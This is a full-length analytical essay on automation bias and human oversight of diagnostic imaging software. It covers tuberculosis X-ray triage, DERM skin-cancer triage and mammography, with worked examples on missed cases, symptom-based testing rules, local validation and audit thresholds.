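Readers can also trust software too little. Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Computer‐Aided Detection Software in Tuberculosis Case Finding*, studied 3,705 outpatients at 13 township health centres in Henan, China. Local radiologists read each chest X-ray, saw the software's result, and then gave a final diagnosis. They disagreed with the software about active tuberculosis in 235 people.

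| First disagreement | People | Radiologist accepted the software's result |
|---|---:|---:|
| Radiologist suspected tuberculosis, software did not | 9 | 5 (56%) |
| Software suspected tuberculosis, radiologist did not | 226 | 30 (13%) |

The radiologists were much more willing to drop a suspicion than to adopt one. But nine X-rays is a very small sample, and some of the five changes of mind were probably correct. An expert panel found that the software missed only six cases in the whole study, so at least three of the radiologists' nine suspicions were false alarms.

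On their first reading, the local radiologists had recognised 25 of the 76 cases that the panel identified, while the software had recognised 70. These counts imply that 45 to 51 of the 226 flagged people had tuberculosis according to the panel. The radiologists accepted only 30 of the 226 flags, so they rejected at least 15 correct ones.

Cao and colleagues suggest that the radiologists lacked confidence in the software. But a radiologist who rejected all 226 flags would have been right about four times in five. For someone asked to name the most likely diagnosis, that is a defensible record. For someone deciding who needs a sputum test, it is a terrible one, because a one-in-five chance of tuberculosis is far above any reasonable cut-off for testing. (In the study, people flagged by either the radiologist or the software went on for further diagnosis, so the rejections need not have harmed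 them.)

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* also found scepticism about software. Second readers who received an incorrect first opinion had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if the opinion came from AI rather than a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8%) than with a human (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

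Readers' trust in software therefore depends on what it reports. In both the British and Chinese studies, they resisted many of its alarms but deferred to it more readily when it found nothing. Part of the reason may be that disease is usually rare, which makes a normal result more believable, and that a normal result means less work. Readers who defer in this way can miss the same disease the software missed.

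### How many missed cases get past both

Suppose a clinic sends a person for the confirmatory test if either the software or the reader finds the image suspicious. Then

joint misses = M × m,

where M is the number of cases the software misses and m is the reader's chance of missing those same cases. Take ten software misses and the median results from Taib and colleagues. A reader who works without seeing the software's result has an m of 0.29, so she finds about seven of the ten and three go home. A reader who sees the result has an m of 0.61. She finds about four, and six go home.

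The easiest mistake is to use the reader's overall miss rate for m. Suppose 80 of 100 cancers are obvious and 20 are faint. The software finds all the obvious ones and misses ten of the faint ones. The reader also finds all the obvious ones and half of the faint ones, so she and the software each have a sensitivity of 90%. The software's ten misses are all faint, and she misses half of those, so they both miss five cancers. Multiplying the ten by her overall miss rate of 10% would give only one.

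She does not have to be biased for this to happen. The cases are simply hard for both of them. If seeing the result then raised her miss rate for faint cancers from 50% to 80%, the joint misses would rise from five to eight. It helps to split m into two parts:

joint misses = M × (m₀ + b),

where m₀ is her chance of missing these cases without the software and b is the increase caused by seeing its result. In the British experiment, m₀ was 0.29 and b was 0.32. Changes in how the clinic presents the result can reduce b, but m₀ falls only with a better reader, a better image or a different test.

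### What second readers of DERM found

NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, which the UK health department commissioned, covers four NHS sites that used the skin-cancer program in routine care. A dermatologist reviewed the patients whom the software proposed to discharge. These reviewers overturned 754 proposed discharges, or 36%, but hospital dermatologists later discharged 307 of those patients. Seven of the 754 cases proved to be cancers, most of them low-risk basal cell carcinomas.

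The second readers overturned 754 proposed discharges, about 108 for each cancer found. Since that was 36% of the total, they must have reviewed about 2,100, or about 300 per cancer.

Two other sets of results suggest how much this yield can vary. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* reports the evaluation in Birmingham and West Suffolk, and *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covers the first three months of DERM's use in Salford.

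| Evaluation | Software decisions reviewed | Overturned | Cancers found | Overturned per cancer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Birmingham and West Suffolk, version A | 1,561 | 583 | 12 | 49 |
| Birmingham and West Suffolk, version B | 1,783 | 734 | 0 | – |
| NIHR ARC KSS, four sites | about 2,100 | 754 | 7 | 108 |
| Salford | 311 | 80 | 4 | 20 |

The four Salford cancers were one squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread, and three basal cell carcinomas. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing human review may be premature. Four is a small number, but hospitals should not assume that the yield at one site will be the same at another.

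None of these dermatologists simply accepted the software's decisions. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, they overturned 37% of version A's proposed discharges and 41% of version B's, although version A's included 12 cancers and version B's included none. Their overturn rate therefore seems to reflect their own caution more than the software's errors. A high overturn rate also does not prove that the check works, because a reader can send hundreds of harmless moles to hospital and still agree with the software to discharge a melanoma that looks harmless.

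The seven cancers in the four-site evaluation are also only the ones that the second readers caught. If they caught 71% of the software's misses, the software missed about ten cancers, and three of those patients went home. If they caught 39%, it missed about 18, and 11 went home. Both percentages come from mammography and serve only as an illustration. The evaluation found no incorrect discharges among patients who returned within six months, the same short follow-up as in Birmingham and West Suffolk.

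The economic results do not settle whether to keep the second read. NIHR ARC KSS estimated that removing it would raise the return on each pound spent in hospitals from £1.70 to £2.00 but lower it from £1.10 to £1.00 in the community service. In another of its models, removing the second read led to slightly lower costs and slightly better health at every site. But the evaluation had limited data on the effects of missed cancers, which the second read is mainly meant to prevent. Staff and patients found the second read reassuring, and some staff opposed removing it.

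### Is a biased check worth keeping?

The reader experiments could support the conclusion that a reader who sees the software's result repeats its mistakes, so her check catches few of them, takes time and makes everyone feel safer than they are. If so, the clinic might as well give her other work.

A reader repeats only some of the software's mistakes. The British readers missed more of the cancers that the software had missed, but they also rejected more of its false alarms. At most sites, the dermatologists overturned more than a third of the software's discharges. Automation bias varies by task and type of error, so a clinic cannot estimate its size from a mammography experiment.

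A biased reader can still catch a substantial share of the software's misses. In the example with ten misses, she finds four, and an unbiased reader would find seven. The clinic proposes to have no reader at all, which would lose the four she finds.

She could be less useful in a clinic than the experiment suggests. Two-thirds of the mammograms in the British test showed cancer, but only one in 560 of the 8,430 AI-negative people in the invented cohort is ill, and people tend to overlook what they rarely see. Software does not reliably correct this tendency. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites research in which computer detection helped people find rare cancers when it was accurate but led them to miss more when it was wrong.

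The objection about time is stronger. A reader who spends 25 seconds on each image with no marks, the median in the British experiment, needs about 59 hours to read all 8,430 AI-negative images. If she catches 39% of the 15 missed cases, she finds six, or one every ten hours. If she caught 71%, she would find 11, or one every five and a half hours. Bias nearly doubles the time needed to find a case, but that time is long mainly because missed cases are rare, and a clinic that cannot spare ten hours per case may not be able to spare five and a half.

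False reassurance can cause harm if the clinic sets its threshold on the assumption that the reader catches more cases than she does. In the earlier example of a radiologist who reads every image, the programme kept its threshold at 50 on the basis that she caught 60% of the cases below it. If she catches only half as many, lowering the threshold to 30 leads to 354 unnecessary tests per extra case found. That is well within the programme's limit of 500, so it should have lowered the threshold. Some ill people then go untested because the programme overestimated how many cases she catches. This is a good reason to measure how many of the software's misses she catches, and to set the threshold accordingly, before deciding whether to remove her.

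### Making the check more independent

The most obvious remedy is for the reader to assess the image before seeing the software's result. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, says this protection requires the fewest resources, but an experiment he led gives it little support. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the software's recommendations by one category. The radiologists followed a wrong recommendation in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw it first, and changed a correct assessment to match a wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 (34%) when they read the image first.

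The two rates do not measure quite the same thing, because some readers who saw the software's result first might have made the same error alone. But reading the image first does not help much if the reader can then change her mind. The clinic should record her first assessment and, if it was suspicious, send the patient for the next test regardless of the software's result. In the Henan study, this rule would have kept the five suspicions that radiologists dropped, and would have added no more than five referrals among 3,705 people. The rule requires a full reading of every image, so it saves the reader no time.

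Heatmaps, which colour the areas that most influenced the software, have produced mixed results. In Pesapane's experiment, they roughly halved both error rates, to 18% and 17%, but the heatmap round always came last, after the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, accuracy generally fell when participants saw a heatmap. Heatmaps also seem poorly suited to preventing omission errors, because software that has missed a cancer is unlikely to colour the right spot.

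Training and accountability might reduce automation bias. *Check the box!* cites flight-simulator studies in which people showed less bias when they were responsible for overall performance, and did better after instructors explained the bias and encouraged them to verify the system. Two-person crews were as biased as individuals, so adding a second reader who sees the same result may waste money. Warnings may not be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even though they knew the system was unreliable.

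Taib and colleagues recommend setting the software to miss fewer cancers, arguing that readers can dismiss the extra false alarms. This would reduce M, the number of cases that depend on the reader. But reading time in their experiment rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more, and the radiologists in Henan dismissed correct warnings along with false ones.

A clinic with little reading time could review only borderline negatives, the images that score just below the threshold. Park and colleagues propose testing this for eye disease. In the invented cohort, ten of the 15 missed cases are among the 2,485 people who scored from 30 to 49. A reader who assessed only those images, without seeing their scores, and caught 71% of the cases would find about seven. A biased reader who checked all 8,430 AI-negative images would find about six and read more than three times as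 many images. The clinic could mix in some higher- and lower-scoring images so that being selected for review doesn't hint at an image's score.

Lowering the threshold to 30 instead would find all ten cases but require 249 confirmatory tests per case. Using a reader would take about two and a half hours of reading per case, plus tests for the people whose images the reader found suspicious. The better choice depends on whether the clinic is shorter of tests or readers. Neither option helps the five ill people who scored below 30, and for some diseases that group may be the larger of the two, as it probably was for macular degeneration in the Seoul eye study.

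Whichever remedy a clinic chooses, it needs to measure m. Pesapane advises radiologists to record every disagreement with the software, which is useful but cannot reveal the cases that both missed. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser recommends regularly testing the software on a separate set of images that represents the clinic's patients. The clinic could test its readers similarly by adding images of known software misses to their normal work, with the readers' agreement and without involving real decisions about patients. About 50 such images would be enough to tell a reader who catches 70% of the software's misses from one who catches 40%.

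## Over-trust when nobody reads the image

A clinic that removes the human reader no longer has to measure how much the software sways her. This eliminates automation bias in a narrow sense, because she can no longer miss a finding as a result of seeing the software's output. But the clinic also loses all the cases she would have caught, and every patient the software misses is sent home.

Automation bias can also affect people who never look at the image, because the image is only one source of information about a patient. A doctor can ask about a cough, a nurse can retake a blurred photograph, a manager can test some of the people the AI marked negative, and a patient can come back. These are the only checks left when the software misses a case, and any of these people may do less because the software has already given an answer.

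### A low tuberculosis score is not a normal X-ray

Suppose a woman with lung cancer and no tuberculosis gets a score of 4. The score is correct, but it can harm her if her doctor files the X-ray as normal and stops asking why she is losing weight. The doctor would be making a scope error, which means treating an answer about one disease as an answer about the whole image.

The wording of results can encourage over-trust. Muyoyeta, Maduskar and colleagues (2014), in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Using a Computer Aided Diagnosis Program*, classed the X-rays of coughing patients in Lusaka as "normal" if they scored 60 or less for tuberculosis. The researchers asked every patient for sputum regardless of the label, but in a clinic's records it could easily mislead. *If not TB, what could it be?*, a study of X-rays from Kenya's 2016 survey, points out that a human reader still has to identify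 anything other than tuberculosis. Under WHO's definition of triage, a patient who comes to a clinic and tests negative, in this case by scoring low, should go on to be investigated for other diagnoses.

Some newer tuberculosis screening products also report other abnormalities. In *User perspectives on the use of X-rays and computer-aided detection for TB*, 19 users rated this feature 4.21 out of 5 for importance, although nobody had independently validated it. *Detection of other pathologies when utilising computer-assisted digital solutions for TB screening* found that the three products it compared did not all report the same abnormalities. A clean report from such a product could mislead a doctor more than a tuberculosis score alone, because the doctor may assume the software checked for everything. The same problem occurs in eye screening, where the review *Barriers and Enablers Influencing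 the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* found four studies noting that the software could not detect eye disease unrelated to diabetes.

It is much less clear how often clinicians stop investigating after a negative result, and some evidence suggests they distrust the software. *Early user experience and lessons learned using ultra-portable digital X-ray* draws on interviews with 26 people from six tuberculosis pilot projects. Staff at only one site trusted the software to replace trained radiologists, and most projects had a radiologist or another clinician interpret the X-ray afterwards. One Zambian clinician looked at the score only after the patient's history and the image. A programme lead feared that clinicians would take a high score as a diagnosis and skip the confirmatory test. However, all six projects had used the software for less than a year, so complacency may not have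 had time to develop.

Staff who cannot read the image are less able to check the software's result. Krogh, Hentze and colleagues (2025), in *Valuable insights into general practice staff's experiences and perspectives*, interviewed 21 staff, mostly nurses, after about four weeks of automated eye screening at 12 Danish practices. The software gave its result as a colour, with green meaning no diabetic changes. One nurse contrasted this with heart tracings, which staff interpret themselves as well as getting the machine's interpretation. A few staff said that if the screening became routine, they would have no choice but to trust it. Nearly all the patients were due to see an eye specialist anyway, which staff found reassuring, so the study cannot show how staff would behave if no specialist visit followed a green result.

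Neither set of interviews measured whether clinicians ordered fewer investigations after a negative result, so that effect remains an inference. Data from Chen and colleagues illustrate the possible harm. At a clinic for people with advanced HIV, qXR flagged only 58 of 116 recorded tuberculosis diagnoses, though this figure is rough because laboratories had confirmed just 24 of the 116. A doctor who ordered no further tests after a low score would have stopped investigating half of these patients.

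### Poor images and expected results

The person who takes the picture might keep a poor one because the software has returned a score for it. The best-known fieldwork, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), found a different problem. Beede and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were using Google's software for diabetic eye disease. The software rejected images below a set quality, and in busy, badly lit rooms it rejected more than a fifth of them. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This frustrated nurses who thought the eye looked healthy, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing the photograph.

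A strict quality check is safer than a lax one, but editing pictures to pass it is risky. A nurse who does this may treat the software's acceptance as proof that the picture is good enough, and nobody looks at the picture afterwards. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later Thai study, could not test this situation because retina specialists also read the images.

The software also scores poor-quality X-rays. For *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, Phillips, Galvan and colleagues (2026) interviewed people involved in the Manila programme in early 2023, about three months after the software arrived. One staff member said that X-rays of patients who had not breathed in deeply tended to score too high. That mistake leads to an unnecessary sputum test, and somebody may notice the pattern. A flaw that lowered the score would send an ill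 person home unnoticed. This evidence does not show how often operators accept poor images that the software has scored, so over-trust by operators is also an inference.

Whoever does the confirmatory test knows that the software flagged the patient. This should matter little for a molecular test run by a machine, but it could matter a lot when the next step is a specialist's judgement. In Manila, radiologists read only the X-rays above the threshold and had to report on each one. A staff member told Phillips and colleagues about sometimes ticking a finding that agreed with the software "even though I don't agree". This is direct evidence, though from only one person, that the software's result can lead a specialist to report a finding they disagree with.

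In the invented cohort, a specialist would see about 17 false alarms for every case and might instead start to expect no disease. Siemens researchers thought that wrong results from their software for finding unremarkable chest X-rays could lead radiologists to expect normal images, according to Radiology Business' *AI shows potential to reduce radiologists’ chest X-ray workload*. They said that the combined reading still needed testing.

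A programme can hide the score from the person who performs or reads the confirmatory test and still give it to the doctor who decides what to do next. The doctor needs the score because one negative sputum sample after a score of 95 is a reason to collect another, as the Khayelitsha household study suggests. If the later samples are negative too, another disease may have caused the high score, and someone should look for it.

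### The manager who hears no complaints

A manager who never tests AI-negative people hears little about missed cases and can easily mistake the lack of reports for evidence of safety. In Manila, Carnimeo and colleagues found that staff often cited the programme's performance data and that their confidence in the threshold grew with it. The staff may well have been right, but they could not have discovered a mistake from the main indicators, which were the share of people referred and the share of positive tests above the threshold.

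Estimates of missed cases can give the same false reassurance. Chen and colleagues cite another project in the Philippines, which estimated that raising qXR's threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 would increase the share of molecular tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9% and the share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. They call these "pseudo-estimates" because most AI-negative people in the project never had a sputum test, but a manager could easily mistake 4.4% for the software's true miss rate.

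Waiting for reports of missed cases is a poor substitute for testing the software. Suppose half of the cohort's 15 missed cases return with symptoms within a year, half of those come to a clinic in the programme, and staff there look up the old score for half of those. The manager would hear of about two. If the software had missed 30 people, he would hear of about four, and he could easily put the difference down to bad luck.

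### Patients who think they have the all-clear

Some participants in Manila believed that the software had given them a complete health check and that a score below the threshold meant they had no disease. One man said, "It's computerized already, that's why it can detect all your diseases." Phillips and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had been screened, half of them with scores below the threshold. The interviews show that patients misunderstand what the screening covers, but not how many do. They took place straight after the screening, so they could not show whether anyone later delayed seeking care.

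Most research on delay after an all-clear is about cancer and involves all-clears from doctors rather than software. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a ‘false alarm’* (Renzi, Whitaker and Wardle, 2015) reviewed 19 studies of people who had seen a doctor about symptoms and been told they did not have cancer. In a study of 242 people with colorectal cancer, diagnosis took 10.2 months for those first given a non-cancer diagnosis and 2.4 months for the others. In a survey of 3,005 women with breast symptoms, the most common reason for not seeing a doctor about a lump was having already seen one about it (15.7%).

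The gap of almost eight months probably overstates the effect of reassurance. A cancer that looks harmless at first is more likely to be misdiagnosed and takes longer to recognise, however the patient behaves. Doctors can also cause delay by sticking to their first diagnosis. Most of the 19 studies were small and relied on what patients recalled after they knew they had cancer.

Renzi and colleagues also found that some people stayed away because a doctor had dismissed them and they feared looking like hypochondriacs. A gate could reduce this problem, since a patient may find it easier to disagree with a computer than with a doctor, or make it worse, since she may leave without having spoken to anyone who could tell her when to return. In *Unintended consequences of an ‘all-clear’ diagnosis for potential cancer symptoms*, patients gave lack of advice about recurring symptoms as one reason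 for not going back, and some thought they should ignore their symptoms because the test had been clear.

The evidence from screening is closer to the case of someone who feels well and gets a low score. Barnett, Weller and colleagues (2018), in *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal*, interviewed 26 people whose bowel cancer was found after a negative screening test. All 26 had cancer, so the study has no comparison group for calculating a delay. Focus group participants in *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result* thought a negative result might make them watch a symptom for a while, but not keep them from the doctor if it persisted. They were predicting their own behaviour, and mostly expected other people, rather than themselves, to delay.

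False reassurance is well documented in patients' own accounts, and one study has linked a doctor's all-clear to a longer wait for diagnosis. Applying these findings to imaging software is reasonable but still an inference.

### A man with a three-week cough

Suppose a man who has been coughing for three weeks comes to the mobile tuberculosis unit and scores 48, where the threshold is 50. Suppose also that 500 of the cohort's 10,000 people have had a cough for at least two weeks, including 40 of the 100 people with tuberculosis. If the software is as accurate for these 500 as for everyone else, 119 of them score from 30 to 49, and four of those 119 have the disease.

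His risk is therefore about 3.4%, compared with 0.4% for everyone in that range of scores. His risk is also almost the same as the 3.5% average among flagged people without a long cough (51 of 1,467). The programme tests all of those people but sends him home because its threshold does not account for his cough.

What happens to him may depend on what the staff see. This comparison comes from reasoning about the case, not from an experiment.

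If the screen shows only "negative", his result looks the same as that of a healthy man who scored 3. A nurse who thinks the result settles the question has no reason to ask about his cough, and a doctor who sees him next week may rule out tuberculosis. The label can also lead to scope error, since staff can't tell from it what the test was negative for.

If the screen shows "48, threshold 50", staff can see that the patient was close to the threshold, and a careful nurse would probably ask for sputum. But another nurse may treat 50 as a firm line, and a third may misread the score as a 48% chance of tuberculosis. Showing the score also does little to help a coughing patient who scored 20. He is at lower risk, but someone still needs to find out why he is coughing.

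An instruction to test people with symptoms regardless of the software's result depends least on what staff think of the software. Manila's rule covered a cough of two weeks or more, coughing up blood, fever, weight loss and night sweats. Under that rule, the man gets tested, provided somebody asks about his cough and he admits to it. Some participants in Manila had come for a report that would clear them for work, so they had a reason not to mention a cough.

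The instruction is the best of the three, and showing the score as well does little harm if staff know what it means. Because a negative sputum test would leave his cough unexplained, his printed result should also state that the software checked only for tuberculosis, that nobody has looked at his X-ray for other diseases, and when to come back if the cough continues.

The same instruction would not work at a clinic where nearly every patient has a cough, because staff would test nearly everyone whatever the software's result. If the clinic cannot afford that many tests, it can at least follow WHO's definition and investigate AI-negative patients for other diseases, with a fixed date for re-examining those who do not improve.

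### What free overrides would cost

Some staff in Manila wanted more than a symptom rule. They still felt responsible for the people they screened and wanted to be able to overrule any result they thought was wrong. They could then have acted on findings other than symptoms, such as a shadow on an X-ray with a low score.

The objection to free overrides is that they bring back the inconsistency the software was supposed to remove. Whether the coughing man gets a test would depend on which nurse was on duty, and perhaps on how hard he argued. Overrides also use up tests. The dermatologists who reviewed DERM's proposed discharges at four NHS sites overturned 36% of them. If staff at the mobile unit did the same, they would send about 3,000 extra people for sputum tests, on top of the 1,570 the software flagged. The laboratory in the earlier example could handle only 2,000 in all.

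The table compares three ways of testing more people while keeping the threshold at 50. The last row shows a pessimistic scenario where staff are no better than chance at picking out the missed cases.

| Who else gets a test | Extra tests | Extra cases found | Unnecessary tests per extra case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone scoring 30–49 | 2,485 | 10 | 248 |
| Everyone with a long cough | 397 | 6 | 65 |
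| 5% of AI-negative people, chosen by staff | 422 | about 1 | 561 |

Testing everyone with a long cough fits within the laboratory's 430 spare tests and finds six more cases. Using those tests on the people who scored just below 50 would find only about two. The result depends on how many ill people have a long cough. If 20 of the 100 ill people had one instead of 40, the rule would find three more cases, with 136 unnecessary tests for each. That is too many for a programme that accepts 99, but still better than lowering the threshold to 30.

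In Manila, a broader symptom rule seems to have been feasible, at least near the threshold. While the threshold was 28, the programme tested only about a ninth as many people in the score band just below it as in the band just above, where nearly everyone qualified. If the lower band held at least as many people as the upper one, staff tested no more than about one in nine people in the lower band.

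Staff should do better than chance, particularly if they can see that a patient is thin, feverish or short of breath, but a programme can check this. It can make testing automatic for a written list of symptoms, allow a small number of other overrides each day, and have staff record the reason for each. After a few hundred overrides, the programme could see whether staff find more than one case in 562 tests, the rate expected from choosing AI-negative people at random.

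## When a deployer can rely on the software alone

A deployer that wants to run an automated gate without a reader is making several claims at once, and should be able to support each of them:

1. The patients are like the people on whom researchers tested the software.
2. Somebody has checked the threshold locally, on the software version now installed.
3. The deployer measures how many AI-negative people have the disease.
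4. Everyone the software flags can get the confirmatory test.
5. A person deals with images the software cannot assess, and with groups that researchers have hardly studied.
6. Staff can send a patient with symptoms for the test whatever her score.
7. A named person has the authority to stop the system, and will do so at a miss rate fixed beforehand.

If a claim turns out to be false, the deployer can sometimes fix the problem by lowering the threshold or restricting which patients the software triages, without bringing back a human reader. In some places, no reader is available.

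### Evidence for each claim

The British Association of Dermatologists wants researchers to study AI in the same clinical setting and population in which clinics will use it, according to NICE's *Safety considerations*. Hardly any product would meet that standard if it were taken literally, so a more workable test is whether a deployer's patients differ from those studied in ways known to matter. In tuberculosis, these include HIV, old scars and how early the disease is. In a letter to the FDA that gave no figures, RSNA (2026) said many radiology practices find that AI models do not perform as expected on their own patients. The contrast between the South African and Kenyan tuberculosis studies also suggests that performance can vary between populations. Where the patients differ in these ways, a deployer can restrict the software to the kinds of patients the studies covered, or give everyone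 the confirmatory test for the first few months and see what the software would have missed.

A practice can also use that trial period to check the threshold locally. The *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from the American College of Radiology and a society for imaging informatics, recommends that practices agree on acceptable performance before testing, and test with local images from different machines and of varying quality. RSNA wants vendors to publish a history of every change and keep old versions available, so that a practice can compare the old and new versions when results shift. If nobody has tested the installed version, the safe course is to return to a tested one.

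Local testing costs money. The American College of Radiology (2026) pointed out in a letter to the FDA that US practices receive no dedicated payment for checking AI, and that small practices will mostly have to rely on the manufacturer's claims. A small clinic could share one test with neighbours that have similar patients and equipment. If it can't arrange a shared test either, it has no good basis for using the software alone.

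Ordinary quality monitoring will not reveal the cases the software misses. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry compares AI results with labels that a language model extracts from radiologists' reports (American College of Radiology, 2026). That is a sensible way to monitor software while radiologists are still writing reports. With an automated gate, nobody writes a report on an AI-negative image, so the registry would have no label to compare with the AI result. The deployer has to test a sample of AI-negative people instead, and it should not publish a sensitivity figure for its own programme until it has done so.

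If flagged patients cannot get the confirmatory test, the programme should raise its threshold or buy more tests. In skin cancer, the next step is an appointment with a dermatologist, and triage can move the backlog from one queue to another. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) records clinical experts' concern that DERM would shift many people with other skin conditions from the urgent queue to the routine one. Those patients might wait longer for a diagnosis that a dermatologist would have given at the first appointment.

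A hospital that adopts DERM still needs dermatologists for the quarter or so of lesions that the software cannot assess, and has to account for their work when it estimates its savings.

People with black or brown skin are the clearest example of a group that researchers have hardly studied. Stakeholders told NICE that fewer than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses are in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups. Of two studies that reported skin colour, one included no people with black skin and the other included 1%. DERM missed no cancers in the company's recent data on black and brown skin, but NICE considered the data too limited. By the rule of three, even if DERM missed none of 30 cancers, its true miss rate could still be 10%.

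NICE therefore requires a health professional to review these patients as well. This denies them the faster route, and it is uncertain how much the review protects them. The reviewer may be no more accurate than DERM because, according to the company, clinicians are also less accurate on darker skin. But the review also produces the missing evidence, since each time the reviewer finds a cancer that DERM had labelled benign, the NHS learns of an error it would not otherwise have known about.

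A symptom rule needs the least evidence, because a long cough raises the chance of tuberculosis whatever the software's accuracy. If the programme cannot apply such a rule, perhaps because it sends results by text message and nobody talks to the patient, it needs a lower decision threshold for every patient.

### Which reader would the patient have had?

Whether the software is accurate enough in a given place depends on what care patients there would otherwise get. NICE compared DERM with dermatologists who assess photographs remotely and with dermatologists who see the patient, using one study by Marsden and colleagues for each.

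| | DERM: sensitivity | Dermatologists: sensitivity | DERM: specificity | Dermatologists: specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dermatologists using photographs | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| Dermatologists seeing the patient | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |

In the first study, DERM missed cancers at twice the dermatologists' rate, but the margins of error for sensitivity are wide (84.7–98.1% for DERM and 88.7–99.5% for the dermatologists). NICE correctly concluded that there was no evidence of DERM being less sensitive, but studies this small could easily fail to detect a real difference, and neither formally tested whether the two were equivalent. In the second study, DERM was slightly better than the dermatologists at identifying cancers and much worse at identifying harmless lesions. That study may overstate the dermatologists' accuracy, because it treated a single dermatologist's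 opinion as the truth for any lesion without a biopsy.

The number of patients DERM would spare a further assessment is even less certain. The company assumed a specificity of 42% for the software in its economic model, and NICE found estimates from 35% to 84.3% for remote dermatologists. About 940 of every 1,000 people referred urgently do not have cancer. At these rates, the software would clear 395 of them, and the dermatologists would clear between 329 and 792. If the highest estimate for dermatologists is right, a hospital that replaced them with DERM would save their time on the first review but send about 400 more people without cancer for further assessment for every 1,000 referred.

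Expert reading is the right comparison only where patients would get it. In the Henan study, the software found 70 of 76 cases, slightly fewer than the expert panel that set the standard but far more than the 25 found by local radiologists. For patients in those townships, the comparison with local radiologists is the relevant one. A deployer with hurried readers should measure those readers' accuracy on test images rather than use a figure from a study in which specialists had as much time as they wanted.

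Without the software, some patients would have no reader or would wait a long time for one. A 2021 national report cited by NICE found at least ten NHS trusts with no consultant dermatologist. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* reports that more than 650,000 people entered the urgent skin cancer pathway in 2023/24 and that 120,000 of them, about 18%, did not get an answer within 28 days. Sensitivity does not measure delay, so a dermatologist who finds 97% of cancers after three months may do less good than software that finds 94% within a week, though the delay hardly matters for a slow-growing basal cell carcinoma.

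A manager could abuse this argument by cutting the number of readers and then defending the software on the grounds that no reader is available. To prevent this, the software should be compared with the best service the same money could buy, including radiologists who read images remotely.

### A tuberculosis programme without a radiologist

Suppose the mobile unit that screened the invented cohort has no radiologist and cannot afford a remote one. Without the software, its staff would test the 500 people who have had a long cough and find the 40 cases among them. With the software, they would test those 500 and everyone else who scores 50 or more.

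| | Tests | Cases found | Missed cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Long cough only | 500 | 40 | 60 |
| Long cough or flagged, sensitivity 85% | 1,967 | 91 | 9 |
| Long cough or flagged, sensitivity 65% | 1,955 | 79 | 21 |

The software adds 51 cases, with about 28 unnecessary tests for each. If local disease is earlier and harder to see than in the published studies (last row), the software still adds 39 cases, with about 36 unnecessary tests for each. That is far below the 99 that the stricter programme in the earlier examples would accept. This programme could therefore greatly overestimate the software's sensitivity and still be right to use it.

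The programme has much less room for error on specificity. If specificity fell from 85% to 60%, staff would need 4,327 tests, but the laboratory can do only 2,000. Checking the threshold locally and securing enough tests therefore come first. The audit of people the AI classifies as negative can start small and grow, provided that those running the programme acknowledge in the meantime that they do not know how many cases it misses.

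### A hospital with a reporting backlog

Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays a week and its radiologists can report 900. After a year, 5,200 images are waiting. If the radiologists read them in order of arrival, every new patient waits almost six weeks for a report, including those with tumours.

Software could remove the most normal-looking images from the radiologists' queue. In the silent trial by Storey and colleagues, it labelled 20% of X-rays as normal and missed a clinically significant finding in about one in 400 of those. At those rates, 200 images a week would go unread and the backlog would shrink by 100 a week. About once a fortnight, the hospital would miss a significant finding that its radiologists would eventually have reported.

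Unlike the tuberculosis unit, the hospital can instead use the software to rank the images and have radiologists read the most suspicious first. If the backlog is temporary, this is clearly better, because urgent findings get a prompt report and someone still reads the low-scoring images a few weeks late.

If the backlog is permanent, sorting the images by score has the same effect as rule-out, because the lowest-scoring images are never read. When radiologists fail to reach the 100 lowest-scoring X-rays every week, 5,200 go unread in a year, perhaps 13 of them with significant findings. Nobody has decided to leave them unread, so nobody audits them or tells the patients. The hospital would do better to declare which images it will not read and apply all seven conditions to them.

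Before relying on the software alone, a hospital should find out what it would cost to have a radiologist read the X-rays. If an outside radiologist charged £10 for each one (an invented price), reading all 5,200 would cost £52,000, or about £4,000 for each significant finding. A hospital that thinks a finding is worth that much should buy the readings.

The hospital and the mobile unit can therefore reach different answers even if their software is equally accurate. The hospital is better placed to meet most of the conditions, because its radiologists can read a random sample of the unread images and take over at once if the results are bad. But its patients have more to lose, because a doctor was worried enough to order the X-ray, the cause could be almost any chest disease, and a radiologist would otherwise have read the image. At the mobile unit, a person with a low score and no cough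 misses only a test that she would not otherwise have had.

### When to stop

A programme that has promised to act on a high miss rate needs to decide how many missed cases will trigger action before the results come in. Suppose the tuberculosis programme tests 3,000 randomly chosen AI-negative people each year. The table shows the chance that the audit finds at least ten cases, or at least eight, assuming that the sputum test detects every case.

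| Missed cases in the cohort | Sensitivity | Average found in audit | Chance of 10 or more | Chance of 8 or more |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 85% | 5.3 | 5% | 17% |
| 30 | 70% | 10.7 | 62% | 83% |
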